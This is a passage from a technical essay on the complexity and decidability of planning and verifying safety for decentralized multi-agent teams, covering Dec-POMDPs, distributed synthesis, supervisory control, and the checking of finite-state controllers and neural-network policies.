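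Finally, that board must obey the rules. Horizontally adjacent cells are in the same row, so their addresses share the row bits. In some run, the two agents receive those cells and each sees a shared bit of the other's address. Both queries are then dangerous, both answers come from the board, and the test applies the horizontal rule to them. Vertically adjacent cells share their column bits, so the same argument covers the vertical rule. The test checks the corner tile in a run where both agents receive the corner. A broken rule anywhere on the board would lose the agents a point in some run, so a joint policy with value zero contains a solution to the puzzle.

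A fast method for the threshold question would thus solve every tiling puzzle quickly, and with it every problem in NEXP.

This proof depends on the agents being separated. Suppose there are three tile types, 0, 1 and 2, each tile's right-hand neighbour must have the next number, and vertical neighbours must have the same number. A board four cells wide has no solution, because the top row begins 0, 1, 2 and nothing can follow. A single controller that received both addresses would still never lose a point. It could answer 0 and 1 for any two cells side by side, and 0 and 0 for identical or vertically adjacent cells, whether or not these answers fit into one board. It would also know which bits were due for checking. Two separated agents cannot adjust their answers to each other, so they need a table that works for every pairing at once.

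The agents can still come close to the threshold. If they answer from a board whose columns read 0, 1, 2, 2, they fail only when agent 1 receives a cell in the third column and agent 2 receives the cell to its right. This happens for 4 of the 256 equally likely pairs of addresses, so the policy's value is −1/64. On the board with a trillion cells, a single faulty pair of neighbours would lower the policy's value by only $2^{-80}$. The theorem is about reaching the threshold exactly, so it leaves open whether planning is easier when a slightly lower value is acceptable.

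### Compared with a single decision-maker

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis settled the corresponding questions for a single agent in 1987. Garrido-Merchán's *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents their results alongside those for teams, and two other 2026 studies add the case of an agent that is unsure which model is right.

| Who decides | Complexity of the threshold question, short horizon | Is there a polynomial-time algorithm? |
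|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state (MDP) | P-complete | Yes |
| One agent with partial observations (POMDP) | PSPACE-complete | Not unless P = PSPACE |
| One agent with partial observations and several candidate models | PSPACE-complete | Not unless P = PSPACE |
| Two or more agents with separate observations (Dec-MDP or Dec-POMDP) | NEXP-complete | No |

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) notes that exact planning under partial observation is PSPACE-hard even for one agent whose observations contain no randomness. But a planner for one agent can examine histories one branch at a time and reuse its memory, because the best action after one history does not depend on what the agent would have done after another. For a team, the branches are linked because agent 1 must take the same action after a given local history whatever agent 2 has seen. An action that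 helps in one branch may do damage in another, so the planner cannot choose actions for each branch separately.

Uncertainty about the model does not have this effect. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) shows that planning stays PSPACE-complete when an agent has a finite set of candidate models and wants a policy that does well in the worst of them. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) found that the extra models make some restricted problems harder. For example, planning is NP-complete if the agent observes only the true state, revealed at random times, but PSPACE-complete if the agent is also unsure how likely each state is to be revealed.

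Occasional communication between the agents does not make planning easier in the worst case. In *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026) model teams whose members can share information only at random times, and classify planning for these teams as also NEXP-complete.

### What depends on an unproved assumption

No polynomial-time algorithm can find the best joint policy in every case. This is proved unconditionally and would hold even if P = NP. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis note in their 1986 paper that P = NP would imply EXP = NEXP. Finding the best joint policy would then be possible in exponential time, but still not in polynomial time.

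It is not known whether exponential time is enough. If EXP differs from NEXP, then every correct algorithm takes more than exponential time on some inputs. The conference version said that the problem most likely requires doubly exponential time. The 2002 version says only superexponential time, which is safer because the assumption doesn't rule out running times between exponential and doubly exponential. The difference would be large in practice, since one more step multiplies the work by a roughly constant factor under exponential growth but can roughly square it under doubly exponential growth. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming* reported in 2014 that all exact algorithms then available had doubly exponential complexity.

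If a planner could quickly translate any team problem into a single-agent POMDP of similar size, it could use the many existing POMDP methods. Garrido-Merchán points out that such a translation can exist only if PSPACE, EXP and NEXP are all the same class. Exact translations into single-agent problems exist, but the resulting problems are exponentially large. A single action in them is a rule that specifies how every agent responds to whatever it may have seen.

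### Teams that act without end

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that no algorithm can decide, for every infinite-horizon POMDP, whether some policy reaches a given value. This holds whether value is measured as discounted total reward, undiscounted total reward or average reward per step.

No algorithm can decide in every case whether a good enough plan exists. This follows from an older result about probabilistic automata. Such an automaton has finitely many states, reads a string of letters and changes state at random after each letter. It is undecidable whether some string brings the automaton to an accepting state with a probability above a given threshold. An agent that observes nothing faces the same question, with its actions as the letters. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that even with finitely many states,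 there are infinitely many probability distributions over them, so a planner may have to search through infinitely many plans to determine whether a good enough one exists.

The undecidability result also applies to teams, because a POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent. Bernstein and colleagues extend it to Dec-MDPs by adding a second agent that sees the full state and cannot influence anything. The undecidability therefore does not come from the agents being separated.

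Separating what agents observe can also cause undecidability by itself. *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (2026) studies observers that each see only some of the events in a system with finitely many states. Each observer reports one symbol from a finite set, and a fixed rule combines the reports into a verdict on what the system has done. The paper proves that no algorithm can always decide whether the observers have local rules that make the verdict correct. This holds even if the combining rule is exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two reports is 1. The paper traces the difficulty to the observers' independent observations rather than the number of symbols they can use. *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2025) gives another undecidability result, for Dec-MDPs in which each agent fully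 observes its own local state and the goals are written in a logic that can compare several runs.

For discounted rewards, undecidability is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Everything after step $h$ is then worth at most

$$\sum_{t=h}^{\infty} 0.9^t = 10 \times 0.9^h,$$

which is below 0.01 once $h$ reaches 66. A planner can solve the 66-step problem, let the agents do anything afterwards, and be within 0.01 of the best possible value. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives a method for teams that gets within any chosen distance of the optimum in finite time and memory. What no algorithm can always settle is whether the optimum reaches $K$ when the two are equal or nearly so. And the 66-step problem, although decidable, is subject to the finite-horizon theorem.

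Planning for only a fixed number of steps fails for average reward, because the rewards from those steps, however many there are, have no effect on the long-run average. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that no algorithm can approximate the best average reward to within a fixed error in every case, even for one agent that observes nothing.

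### Whether the worst case matters

One could object that the theorem has little bearing on the robot teams people build, because those teams aren't meant to solve tiling puzzles and the hard inputs may be rare or strange.

This objection has good support. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) cites 2007 evidence from Allen and Zilberstein that many problems can be solved much faster than the worst-case bound suggests, and adds that planners can find exact optima for a growing set of small and medium-sized problems. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks for learning agents. A particular benchmark need not be hard just because the general problem is hard in the worst case, so the paper measures how much hidden information and coordination matter in each task. Planning is also provably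 easier for some kinds of teams. Goldman and Zilberstein show that the complexity of planning for a Dec-MDP drops to NP-complete when the agents' transitions and observations are independent of one another.

The problem can be hard even for a small team with accurate sensors and a short horizon. The tiling construction needs only two agents, 84 steps for a board with a trillion cells, and noise-free observations that together reveal the whole state. The hardness comes from agents that receive different information, remember it, and later have to act in ways that fit together, as many real teams do. The construction is extreme in that almost any pair of histories can occur together, and a single mismatch in any pair spoils the result. Real tasks may be more forgiving, but the theorem provides no way to tell how forgiving a given task is.

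Large teams add a difficulty that the theorem does not cover, because Bernstein and colleagues fix the number of agents, which keeps the tables in the input manageable. Garrido-Merchán calculates that twenty agents with five actions each have about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ joint actions, so even writing down the model becomes impractical. If many of the agents are interchangeable, a planner can count how many take each action instead of tracking who takes which. Karabulut and Braun show that the size of the model and the computation needed to evaluate a policy then grow only polynomially with the number of agents. However, the number of policies grows very rapidly, because each policy must now respond to every possible count of observations.

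The theorem also does not establish how often hard inputs occur, or at what size they become unmanageable. Showing that planning is hard on average would require specifying how likely each input is and proving a different result. An algorithm could be fast on every team that anyone will ever build and still take more than polynomial time on infinitely many others.

This limits how much the second premise supports the argument against safety guarantees. The premise is true of methods meant to work for every team, but a guarantee is about one particular team. A planner may well find that team's best joint policy and prove that it is the best, as is easy for the two servers. However, the developer cannot count on the planner to finish in reasonable time on the next team. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that the complexity results describe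 the worst case, but that most real-world problems are intractable to solve optimally anyway.

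## Whether asking only for safety is easier

If the best joint policy is too hard to find, a developer could settle for any joint policy that keeps the team out of the bad states. The argument's third premise is that finding such a policy is no easier. Whether that is true depends mostly on whether the agents may refuse to act, which is not part of the premise.

### Planning without probabilities or rewards

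Brafman, Shani and Zilberstein (2013), in *Qualitative Planning under Partial Observability in Multi-Agent Domains*, removed the probabilities and rewards from the Dec-POMDP. Their qualitative Dec-POMDP, or QDec-POMDP, lists the possible starting states, the states each joint action may lead to, and the combinations of observations the agents may then receive. It also has a set $G$ of goal states and a horizon $T$. A joint policy is a solution if every possible run, however unlikely, ends in a goal state.

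To test a joint policy, one can keep track of every state the team may be in, together with the part of the policy that still lies ahead. Write $\beta_t$ for the set of these pairs after $t$ steps. At the start, $\beta_0$ pairs each possible starting state with the whole policy. After that,

$$\beta_t = \{(s', q_o) : (s,q)\in\beta_{t-1},\; s'\in\delta(s,a_q),\; o\in\omega(a_q,s')\}.$$

Here $a_q$ is the joint action that policy $q$ prescribes first, $\delta(s,a_q)$ is the set of states it may lead to, $\omega(a_q,s')$ is the set of joint observations that may follow, and $q_o$ is the rest of the policy after joint observation $o$. The policy is a solution if every state in $\beta_T$ is a goal state.

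In the server example, suppose the goal is that the service is still running after one round. If both agents restart when needed, $\beta_1$ includes the failed state, because both servers may need a restart. The policy therefore fails the test, even if both servers need a restart only once in a billion rounds.

The strict safety requirement fits this form because a modeller can make every bad state permanent and count all other states as goals. A run then ends in a goal state only if it never entered a bad one.

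Brafman and colleagues proved that finding a solution is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, if the horizon is no longer than the number of states. The problem is in NEXP because a checker can write out a joint policy and compute the sets $\beta_t$ in exponential time. For hardness, they reuse the five phases of the tiling proof but replace the random draws with nondeterministic choices. If an agent echoes its address wrongly or names a tile that doesn't fit, the team reaches a dead end instead of losing a point. Agents that answer from one correct tiling always reach the goal, and any other joint policy reaches a dead end in some run. The problem stays NEXP-complete even when the agents' combined observations reveal the whole state.

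Brafman and colleagues were somewhat surprised that such a different objective had the same complexity. They took this to confirm that the difficulty comes mainly from acting separately on partial information, rather than from chance. The result is less surprising given that the agents in Bernstein and colleagues' proof already had to avoid losing a point in every possible run, so the exact probabilities didn't matter as long as they were above zero.

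Weaker safety requirements are no easier in the worst case. A limit on expected cost, with no demand for reward, is the threshold question with the costs written as negative rewards. A chance constraint is the threshold question for a team that loses one point when it first enters a bad state. Both include the strict requirement as the case of a zero limit, so both are at least as hard. (A generous limit might still make planning easier, which this argument does not rule out.)

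In practice, dropping the probabilities did help. Brafman and colleagues translated a deterministic version of their model into classical planning, for which powerful software already existed, and solved significantly larger problems than the Dec-POMDP algorithms of the time could. Their method looks for one plan for the whole team, in which an agent must take the same action in any two branches that it cannot tell apart. The method treats two branches as indistinguishable to an agent if the agent would consider the same set of states possible in both. Branches that an agent cannot tell apart always give the same set, so the agents can carry out any plan the method finds. But branches that an agent could tell apart sometimes give the same set too, so the method can miss solutions.

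The hardness proof also assumes that each agent must name a tile when asked. If agents could stay silent without penalty, two silent agents would be safe and nobody would need to solve the puzzle. The server model has a similar harmless action, since two agents that always wait never cause an outage. Finding a safe joint policy for the servers is therefore trivial unless the owner also requires the agents to do something. If they must perform at least one needed restart in every round where there is one, no joint policy can meet that requirement and stay safe, for the same reason as in Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's one-step problem.

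### Two processes that run forever

With a finite horizon, a planner can at least list all the joint policies. Servers usually run with no fixed end, so even listing them may be impossible.

*Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of such systems to a problem Alonzo Church posed in 1957. Given a specification of acceptable behaviour, an algorithm must construct a program that reads an endless stream of inputs, gives an output after each one, and meets the specification whatever the inputs are. If no such program exists, the algorithm should report that. Büchi and Landweber proved in 1969 that an algorithm can always do this for a single program.

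In 1990, Pnueli and Rosner studied the distributed synthesis problem, in which several programs, or processes, each read only part of the input. They wrote specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes infinite runs with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "next". They proved the problem undecidable even for two processes that read separate inputs and cannot communicate.

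Walukiewicz's *Synthesis with finite automata* gives a short proof that uses Turing machines, which are idealised computers with an unlimited tape. A configuration of such a machine records its internal state, the tape's contents and the machine's position on the tape. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a Turing machine started on an empty tape will ever halt.

The proof turns any Turing machine into a specification for two processes. Each process receives some number of waiting signals, possibly none, and then a start signal that repeats forever. Once the start signal arrives, the process must write out a configuration of the machine, one symbol at a time. The specification has three main rules:

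- A process that received no waiting signals writes the machine's starting configuration.
- If both processes start at the same moment, they write the same configuration.
- If process 2 starts one step after process 1, it writes the configuration that comes directly after the one process 1 writes.

A process that has waited three steps cannot tell whether the other has waited three or four, so its answer has to fit both cases. The first rule requires the answer after no waiting to be the starting configuration. The third rule then requires process 2's answer after one step to be the machine's next configuration, and the second requires process 1's answer after one step to be the same. Repeating this argument shows that both processes must answer a wait of $i$ steps with the machine's $i$-th configuration. If the machine runs forever, they can always do so. If it halts after 50 steps, there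 is no 51st configuration, and some pair of inputs leads to a violation. Suitable processes therefore exist exactly when the machine never halts, so an algorithm that could always determine whether they exist would solve the halting problem.

This works much like the tiling proof, in which two separated agents had to answer from one shared, finite board, except that a machine's list of configurations may never end.

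The specification is a safety property because a wrong symbol breaks it at an identifiable point and it does not require anything to happen eventually. Walukiewicz notes that the problem remains undecidable when a specification restricts only the finite beginnings of runs. *Distributed synthesis is simply undecidable* (Schewe, 2014) extended the result to simple safety specifications.

*Distributed Synthesis for LTL Fragments* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2013) examines how simple a specification has to be for the problem to become decidable. If the specification is a single "always" in front of rules that compare each step only with the next, the problem is decidable in exponential memory when the processes read entirely separate inputs. Adding a third process that reads the inputs of two others makes it undecidable again. Without the "next" operator, the problem is decidable however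 the processes are connected, if the specification consists of safety assumptions about the environment and separate guarantees of safety, reachability or liveness. It is still NEXP-complete, as is planning for a short horizon.

The rule "never restart both servers at once" applies to each moment separately, so it needs no "next" operator. But a specification usually needs one to describe how the servers change from one step to the next. In a Dec-POMDP, the transition function describes these changes.

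A common way to avoid the undecidability is to limit the size of the programs. In bounded synthesis, as *Parameterized Synthesis* (2014) defines it, the developer sets a maximum size for each process and for the combined system, which leaves finitely many candidates to try. A developer who keeps raising the limits will eventually find a finite solution if one exists. If none exists, the search goes on forever, and no general method can detect this.

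### When one process knows more than the other

Finkbeiner and Schewe showed in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* that the full LTL synthesis problem is decidable for an arrangement of processes if and only if the arrangement has no information fork. An arrangement has an information fork if two processes that are still to be designed receive information from the environment, directly or through other processes, and neither can work out everything that the other has received. Checking for a fork takes time at most proportional to $n^2 v$ for $n$ processes and $v$ variables.

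The two server agents form an information fork because each sees only its own server. If the second agent could also see the first server, the fork would disappear, since the second agent would have all the first agent's information and could predict its actions. A pipeline, in which only the first process reads outside input and each process passes messages to the next, has no fork for the same reason. A ring of five processes that pass messages in both directions has a fork, because the environment can send information around one side of the ring that never reaches a process on the other side. Finkbeiner and Schewe show that removing one of the two processes in this fork, or fixing its program in advance, makes the problem decidable.

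When there is no fork, the processes can be ordered from best to worst informed. The algorithm merges equally informed processes and then eliminates them one at a time, starting with the best informed. Chatterjee and colleagues note that the running time of such methods can grow as a tower of exponentials, so a decidable arrangement may still take far too long for any computer to solve.

Communication does not solve the problem unless the messages are reliable. Bollig and colleagues studied two processes that send each other all the information they have in every round, where one of the two messages may get lost, but never both. They showed in a computer-checked proof that synthesis is still undecidable for safety specifications, because a process cannot detect whether its latest message arrived.

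Each round has three possible outcomes, so after $r$ rounds there are $3^r$ possible delivery histories. These histories form a chain in which any two neighbours look the same to one of the processes. That process must behave identically in both, so a rule about single runs can relate the outputs along the whole chain. Bollig and colleagues use the chain to store a number $c$ by marking a fraction $3^{-c}$ of the histories. Two such numbers are enough to simulate a counter machine, for which halting is undecidable.

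The problem would be decidable if both processes learned after every round which messages had arrived. More generally, Bollig and colleagues show that, for any pattern of message loss that a finite automaton can describe, synthesis is decidable exactly when the two processes can repeatedly agree on a common value within a bounded number of rounds.

### Supervisors that can only forbid

Results in control engineering seem to contradict this. In supervisory control, which Ramadge and Wonham developed in the 1980s, a finite automaton describes every sequence of events that a system can produce. A supervisor observes some events and can forbid some. It cannot forbid uncontrollable events, such as a breakdown, and it cannot make anything happen. A decentralised system has several supervisors, each of which observes and controls its own set of events. In the standard version, any supervisor that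 controls an event can block it without the others' agreement. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015) gives the example of a road network, where supervisors may have to close streets leading to a blocked tunnel even if they see no problem themselves.

Deciding whether suitable supervisors exist is easy if safety is the only requirement. Muscholl and Schewe (2014) remark in a footnote to *Controlling Loosely Cooperating Processes* that the supervisors can simply block every action they are able to. It is then enough to check whether the remaining, uncontrollable events can lead to a bad state. If they can, no supervisors are safe, because any others would allow at least the same runs. If they cannot, blocking everything possible is a solution. This check is an ordinary search through the states of the system,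 regardless of how many supervisors there are or what they observe.

The problem can remain decidable even when the supervisors must allow some behaviour. *Recent Results on Computational Issues in Supervisory Control* (Rohloff and Lafortune, 2003) describes a version in which an owner specifies a set of event sequences that must remain possible and a larger set that the system must never leave. An algorithm can compute the smallest behaviour the supervisors can achieve that includes the first set, then check whether it stays within the second. This works for several supervisors, as long as the owner accepts that the system may get stuck.

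The situation changes when the system must be nonblocking, which means that from every point it can reach, it must still be able to complete its task. Rohloff and Lafortune's survey shows where the boundary lies:

| Who controls the system | The system may get stuck | The system must always be able to finish |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor with partial observations | Decidable | Decidable |
| Two or more supervisors with different observations | Decidable | Undecidable |

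Researchers have proved the undecidable case in different ways. *Effective control synthesis for DES under partial observations* (Lamouchi and Thistle, 2000) solves a problem about infinite behaviour for one supervisor and shows that its natural extension to several supervisors is undecidable. *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control* (Tripakis, 2001) reaches a similar result by studying what separate observers can jointly determine. *Undecidability in decentralized supervision* (Thistle, 2005) returns to the question.

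The simple test fails here because it assumes that the most restrictive choice is the safest. That is true if the system is allowed to get stuck, since forbidding more can never make it less safe. But if the system must keep going, forbidding too much is also a failure, so the supervisors need a combination of restrictions somewhere in between. A single supervisor that sees every event can find suitable restrictions with a procedure Walukiewicz describes, which removes the states with no way forward, then the states from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed one, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. With several supervisors, however, the state of the system does not determine what each of them has seen, and their histories can grow without limit.

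Muscholl and Schewe's theorem shows the contrast within a single model. The processes run at their own pace and sometimes perform an action together, but learn nothing else about each other when they do. Safety is trivial in this model, as the footnote explains. If every process must eventually reach a final state, the problem is decidable in exponential time for two processes but undecidable for three.

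The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which is to decide, given a list of pairs of words, whether the first words of some sequence of pairs join up to form the same text as the second words. For the pairs (a, ab) and (ba, a), taking both in order gives "aba" each time. In the model, one process spells out the first words and another the second words, while a third checks either that they used the same sequence of pairs or that they produced the same text. The two spelling processes have no information about which check is under way, so they are guaranteed to finish only if they follow a real solution. No algorithm can decide in every case whether such a solution exists.

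Undecidability also depends on how much choice the owner leaves. If the owner specifies exactly which event sequences should remain possible, an algorithm can decide whether suitable supervisors exist, even for several supervisors that must always be able to finish. Rohloff and Lafortune report that this takes polynomial time for a fixed number of supervisors and is PSPACE-complete when the number can grow. These results assume the standard rule for combining the supervisors' decisions. Ritsuka and Rudie (2022), in *Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems*, show that if designers may combine the decisions in any way they like, the problem is undecidable even for an exact specification.

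### Whether the agents may refuse to act

The results from distributed synthesis and supervisory control are consistent because the two fields allow a controller to do different things. In distributed synthesis, a process must give an output after every input, while a supervisor may forbid everything it controls and let the system stop. Walukiewicz shows how to write Church's problem as a supervisory control problem, but he has to require, among other things, that the controller has no deadlocks.

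The same translation works for Pnueli and Rosner's two processes. The system alternates between inputs, which no controller can forbid, and outputs, and it halts unless each controller leaves at least one of its outputs available. If halting is acceptable, two controllers that forbid all their outputs satisfy the Turing machine specification without computing anything. If halting is not acceptable, the controllers have to write out the machine's configurations, and the problem is undecidable. This undecidability also applies to Melcer and colleagues' shields, which filter a team's actions while it runs, because they require that every agent always has a permitted action.

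A Dec-POMDP is closer to distributed synthesis, because every agent must choose an action at every step. A modeller can add a "wait" action, but that does not make waiting safe. Warehouse robots can usually stop where they are, but aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. If a team that always waits never reaches a bad state, then always waiting is a safe joint policy and the search is over. If the team does reach one, a safe joint policy may still exist, because agents, unlike supervisors, can take actions that prevent harm. For example, a server might crash unless its agent restarts it in time. The planner then has to search the policies in which agents do more than wait, which in the worst case is as hard as the tiling puzzle.

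The third premise is therefore false if the team can always stop safely and its owner accepts that it may stop. Most owners want a team that must keep working, and for such a team the premise is true in the worst case. Even then, it applies only to methods that must work for every team. The two server agents can simply take turns, a rule that can be found without solving the general synthesis problem. If a server that needs a restart can wait one extra step, the agents never cause an outage and every needed restart gets done.

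## Checking a joint policy that is already fixed

Once a developer has found a rule such as taking turns, someone still has to show that it is safe. The argument's fourth premise is that showing this is as hard as designing the team.

For a team of a few agents, the premise is false if the joint policy is a written-out table or a set of controllers with small memories. It is closer to true when the policy is a program or a neural network, because a short description can then specify very complicated behaviour.

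### Written-out policies

A local policy for a fixed number of steps is a tree. Each node holds an action, and each branch is an observation that leads to the next action. A program can check the strict safety requirement with Brafman and colleagues' test by listing, step by step, every combination of a state and each agent's position in its tree that the team could reach.

Suppose two agents each have two actions and two observations, in a model with 100 states. Over ten steps, each agent's tree has 1,023 nodes. Nodes at the same depth form 349,525 pairs, so the program lists at most about 35 million combinations of a state and a pair of nodes. A planner for the same team would have 2²⁰⁴⁶ joint policies to choose from.

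For a fixed number of agents, this check takes time polynomial in the combined length of the model and the policy. It can take time exponential in the length of the model alone, as in Bernstein and colleagues' proof. If EXP and NEXP differ, designing the policy takes even longer in the worst case.

Agents that run for a long time cannot store such large trees, so they need policies in a more compact form. The amount of computation needed to check a policy depends on its form.

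### Controllers with a fixed memory

A finite-state controller replaces the tree with a fixed set of memory nodes. In the version that *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* uses, the current node determines the agent's action or the probability of each action. The action and the next observation then determine the next node or the probability of each possible next node.

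If every agent has such a controller, the team's future depends only on the current state $s$ and the agents' current nodes $q = (q_1,\dots,q_n)$. The combinations of the two form a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its present position. The probability of moving from one combination to another is

$$\Pr(s',q' \mid s,q) = \sum_{a} \Pr(a \mid q) \sum_{o} \Pr(s',o \mid s,a) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(q_i' \mid q_i,a_i,o_i).$$

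A checker finds the policy's value by solving a system of linear equations, one for each combination. The strict safety requirement is simpler to check, because the checker only has to follow every move that has a positive probability and see whether any path reaches a bad state. This search ends even if the team runs forever, since there are finitely many combinations. This is the clearest case against the fourth premise. Checking two given finite controllers only requires searching a finite graph, even though no algorithm can always decide whether two separate processes can meet a safety specification forever.

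Suppose the two servers run indefinitely and may need a restart at any time. Each agent's controller has two nodes, "my turn" and "not my turn", and switches between them at every step. An agent restarts its server if it has the turn and sees that the server needs a restart. In this common variant, the action depends on both the node and the latest observation. With five states and two nodes per agent, there are 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 combinations of state and nodes. If the first agent starts with the turn and the second without it, the team can reach only 8 combinations, and the service is running in all 8. If the second agent's clock might be one step ahead, the modeller can add a start in which both agents have the turn, and the search then finds an outage.

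The weakness of this method is how quickly the number of combinations grows as agents are added. That number is the number of states times the product of the agents' memory sizes. With 100 states and 10 memory nodes per agent, five agents have 100 × 10⁵ = 10⁷ combinations, which an ordinary computer can search quickly. Twenty agents have 100 × 10²⁰ = 10²². A computer examining a billion combinations per second would need about 300,000 years to check them all, and storing one bit for each would take more than a billion terabytes. Computer scientists call this growth "state explosion".

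The number is an upper limit, and there are several ways to avoid listing every combination. In the Orchard game, the model that Volk and colleagues built has 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions. A decision diagram, which stores repeated parts of a table only once, represents all the transitions with 946 nodes. Merging states that behave the same way removes 95% of them. If twenty agents are interchangeable and share one ten-node controller, a checker can count how many agents are at each node instead of tracking each agent, as Karabulut and Braun do for actions. This gives about 10 million possible sets of counts, and combining them with the states gives 10⁹ combinations instead of 10²².

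A checker can also look for an invariant, a set of combinations that includes every possible start and that no step can leave. If the set contains no bad state, the team is safe forever. For twenty servers whose agents take turns in a circle, one invariant is "exactly one agent has the turn, and the service is running". This is true at the start, and it stays true because at each step at most one agent restarts its server and the turn passes to the next agent. The same short proof works for any number of agents. A developer who knows why a policy is safe can often avoid state explosion this way, but if the policy came from a search or from training, there may be no known invariant that works.

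### Programs about what agents know

*Knowledge-Based Policies for Qualitative Decentralized POMDPs* (Saffidine, Schwarzentruber and Zanuttini, 2018) studies a much more compact way to write a joint policy. Each agent gets a program whose conditions refer to what it knows, including what it knows about the other agents' knowledge.

In their example, Alice tries to fly to meet Bob, but there may be a strike. Bob listens to the radio and goes to the station if he knows about the strike, and to the airport otherwise. If there is a strike, Alice takes the train and also listens to the radio. If the radio has not announced the strike, she knows that Bob doesn't know about it, so after arriving at the station she goes on to the airport to meet him. Alice's program expresses the condition "if I know that Bob does not know about the strike" in one line, whereas a tree would list the observations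 that lead to it.

Every deterministic joint policy can be written as such a program, with a length at most proportional to the size of the policy's trees. For some families of problems, Saffidine and colleagues found programs of polynomial length. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no form that lets an agent look up its next action quickly is that short for these problems. However, agents using the programs have to reason while they act, and working out an agent's next action is PSPACE-complete.

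Checking whether the programs always reach the goal within a given number of steps is also PSPACE-complete. A single run that fails to reach the goal in time refutes the programs, and a checker can search for one using polynomial memory. To prove hardness, Saffidine and colleagues add an action that achieves the goal, so checking the programs reveals whether an agent takes it. Planning for the same compact models is NEXP-complete. Checking is therefore easier than planning unless PSPACE equals NEXP, which most theorists doubt but nobody has disproved.

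Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always decide whether the programs finish in every possible run. The question is decidable for a single agent because its knowledge of the world can be represented by the set of states it considers possible, and a finite model has only finitely many such sets. In a team, Alice's next action may depend on what Bob knows about what she knows, and so on, and no fixed amount of memory can represent every level of this knowledge.

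### Neural networks as policies

Akintunde, Botoeva, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2020) developed a method for checking teams of neural agents over a limited number of steps. Their agents had no memory, so each action depended only on the latest observation. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extended such checks to teams whose networks carry memory from one step to the next.

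Their method suits networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit has two modes, and in each mode its output is a linear function of its input. A checker can therefore describe the networks, their surroundings and a violation of the requirement as a list of linear inequalities with yes-or-no variables for the modes. A solver then determines whether all the inequalities can hold at once. If they cannot, no run violates the requirement. Each step needs a new copy of every unit, so the number of variables grows linearly with the number of steps, and the number of ways to set the yes-or-no variables grows exponentially.

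Memory makes the check harder because the state of the environment no longer determines what the agents will do next. The checker also has to track every value each agent's memory could take, and that memory is a list of real numbers that can depend on everything the agent has seen.

A faster method carries an upper and a lower limit for each quantity from step to step, but the limits can become far too wide. Hosseini and colleagues give the example of a small network that takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and adds its previous output to the next one. Its output is always zero, but the limits allow it to rise by 1 at every step and reach 3 at the third. The output depends on the difference between two quantities computed from the same inputs, and the method ignores this connection because it limits each quantity separately. The overestimate also grows, because each output includes the previous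 one. The method can therefore confirm that a network is safe, but when it fails to do so, the network may still be safe.

For a single agent landing a simulated spacecraft, an older method by Akintunde and colleagues (2019) turned the network's repeated use of its memory into one long memoryless network. In Hosseini and colleagues' comparison, this method took about 23 seconds to check one step and more than two hours to check five, and it exceeded the 10,000-second limit on six. The 2025 method, which combines the solver with the step-by-step limits, checked ten steps in less than ten minutes.

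The team test was small, with two or four agents that had to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. Each agent had 16 memory units, and the checks covered at most nine steps. Even so, the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The requirements concerned only whether the first agent reached a landmark and stayed there or kept returning, so the test provides no evidence about checking for collisions.

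For endless runs, Hosseini and colleagues prove the problem undecidable, even for a single agent that sees everything. A network that stores exact real numbers can simulate any Turing machine, so checking what it will eventually do includes the halting problem. Real computers store numbers with limited precision, which makes every such network a finite-state controller in principle. But 16 memory units of 32 bits each can hold 2⁵¹² different contents, far too many to list. (Akintunde and colleagues had published a similar undecidability result for networks without memory in 2022. Hosseini and colleagues point out an error in its proof, which builds a function with a sudden jump from finitely many continuous pieces.)

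Undecidability does not rule out a proof for a particular network. Hosseini and colleagues used invariants to prove that one network would keep a pole balanced on a moving cart forever, and each check took less than 12 seconds. For another network, two of the four checks ran out of time. Their model of the cart replaced trigonometric functions with piecewise linear approximations, so the guarantee applies to that approximation.

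| Form of the joint policy | Checking a limited number of steps | Checking an endless run |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | Polynomial in the size of the model and the trees, for a fixed number of agents | Would need infinite trees |
| Finite-state controllers | Polynomial in the size of the model and the controllers, for a fixed number of agents | The same |
| Programs about knowledge | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
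| Neural networks with memory | Decidable, but running times grew almost exponentially in tests | Undecidable with exact real numbers |

### What probabilistic model checkers compute

Checking a chance constraint or a limit on expected cost requires computing probabilities or expected costs as well as searching for bad states. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm build a Markov model from a short description and compute these values. If the joint policy is fixed, the model is the Markov chain of states and memory nodes.

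Write $x(z)$ for the probability that a team now at combination $z$ ever reaches a bad state. This is 1 if $z$ is already bad and 0 if no bad state is reachable from $z$. Everywhere else,

$$x(z) = \sum_{z'} \Pr(z' \mid z)\, x(z').$$

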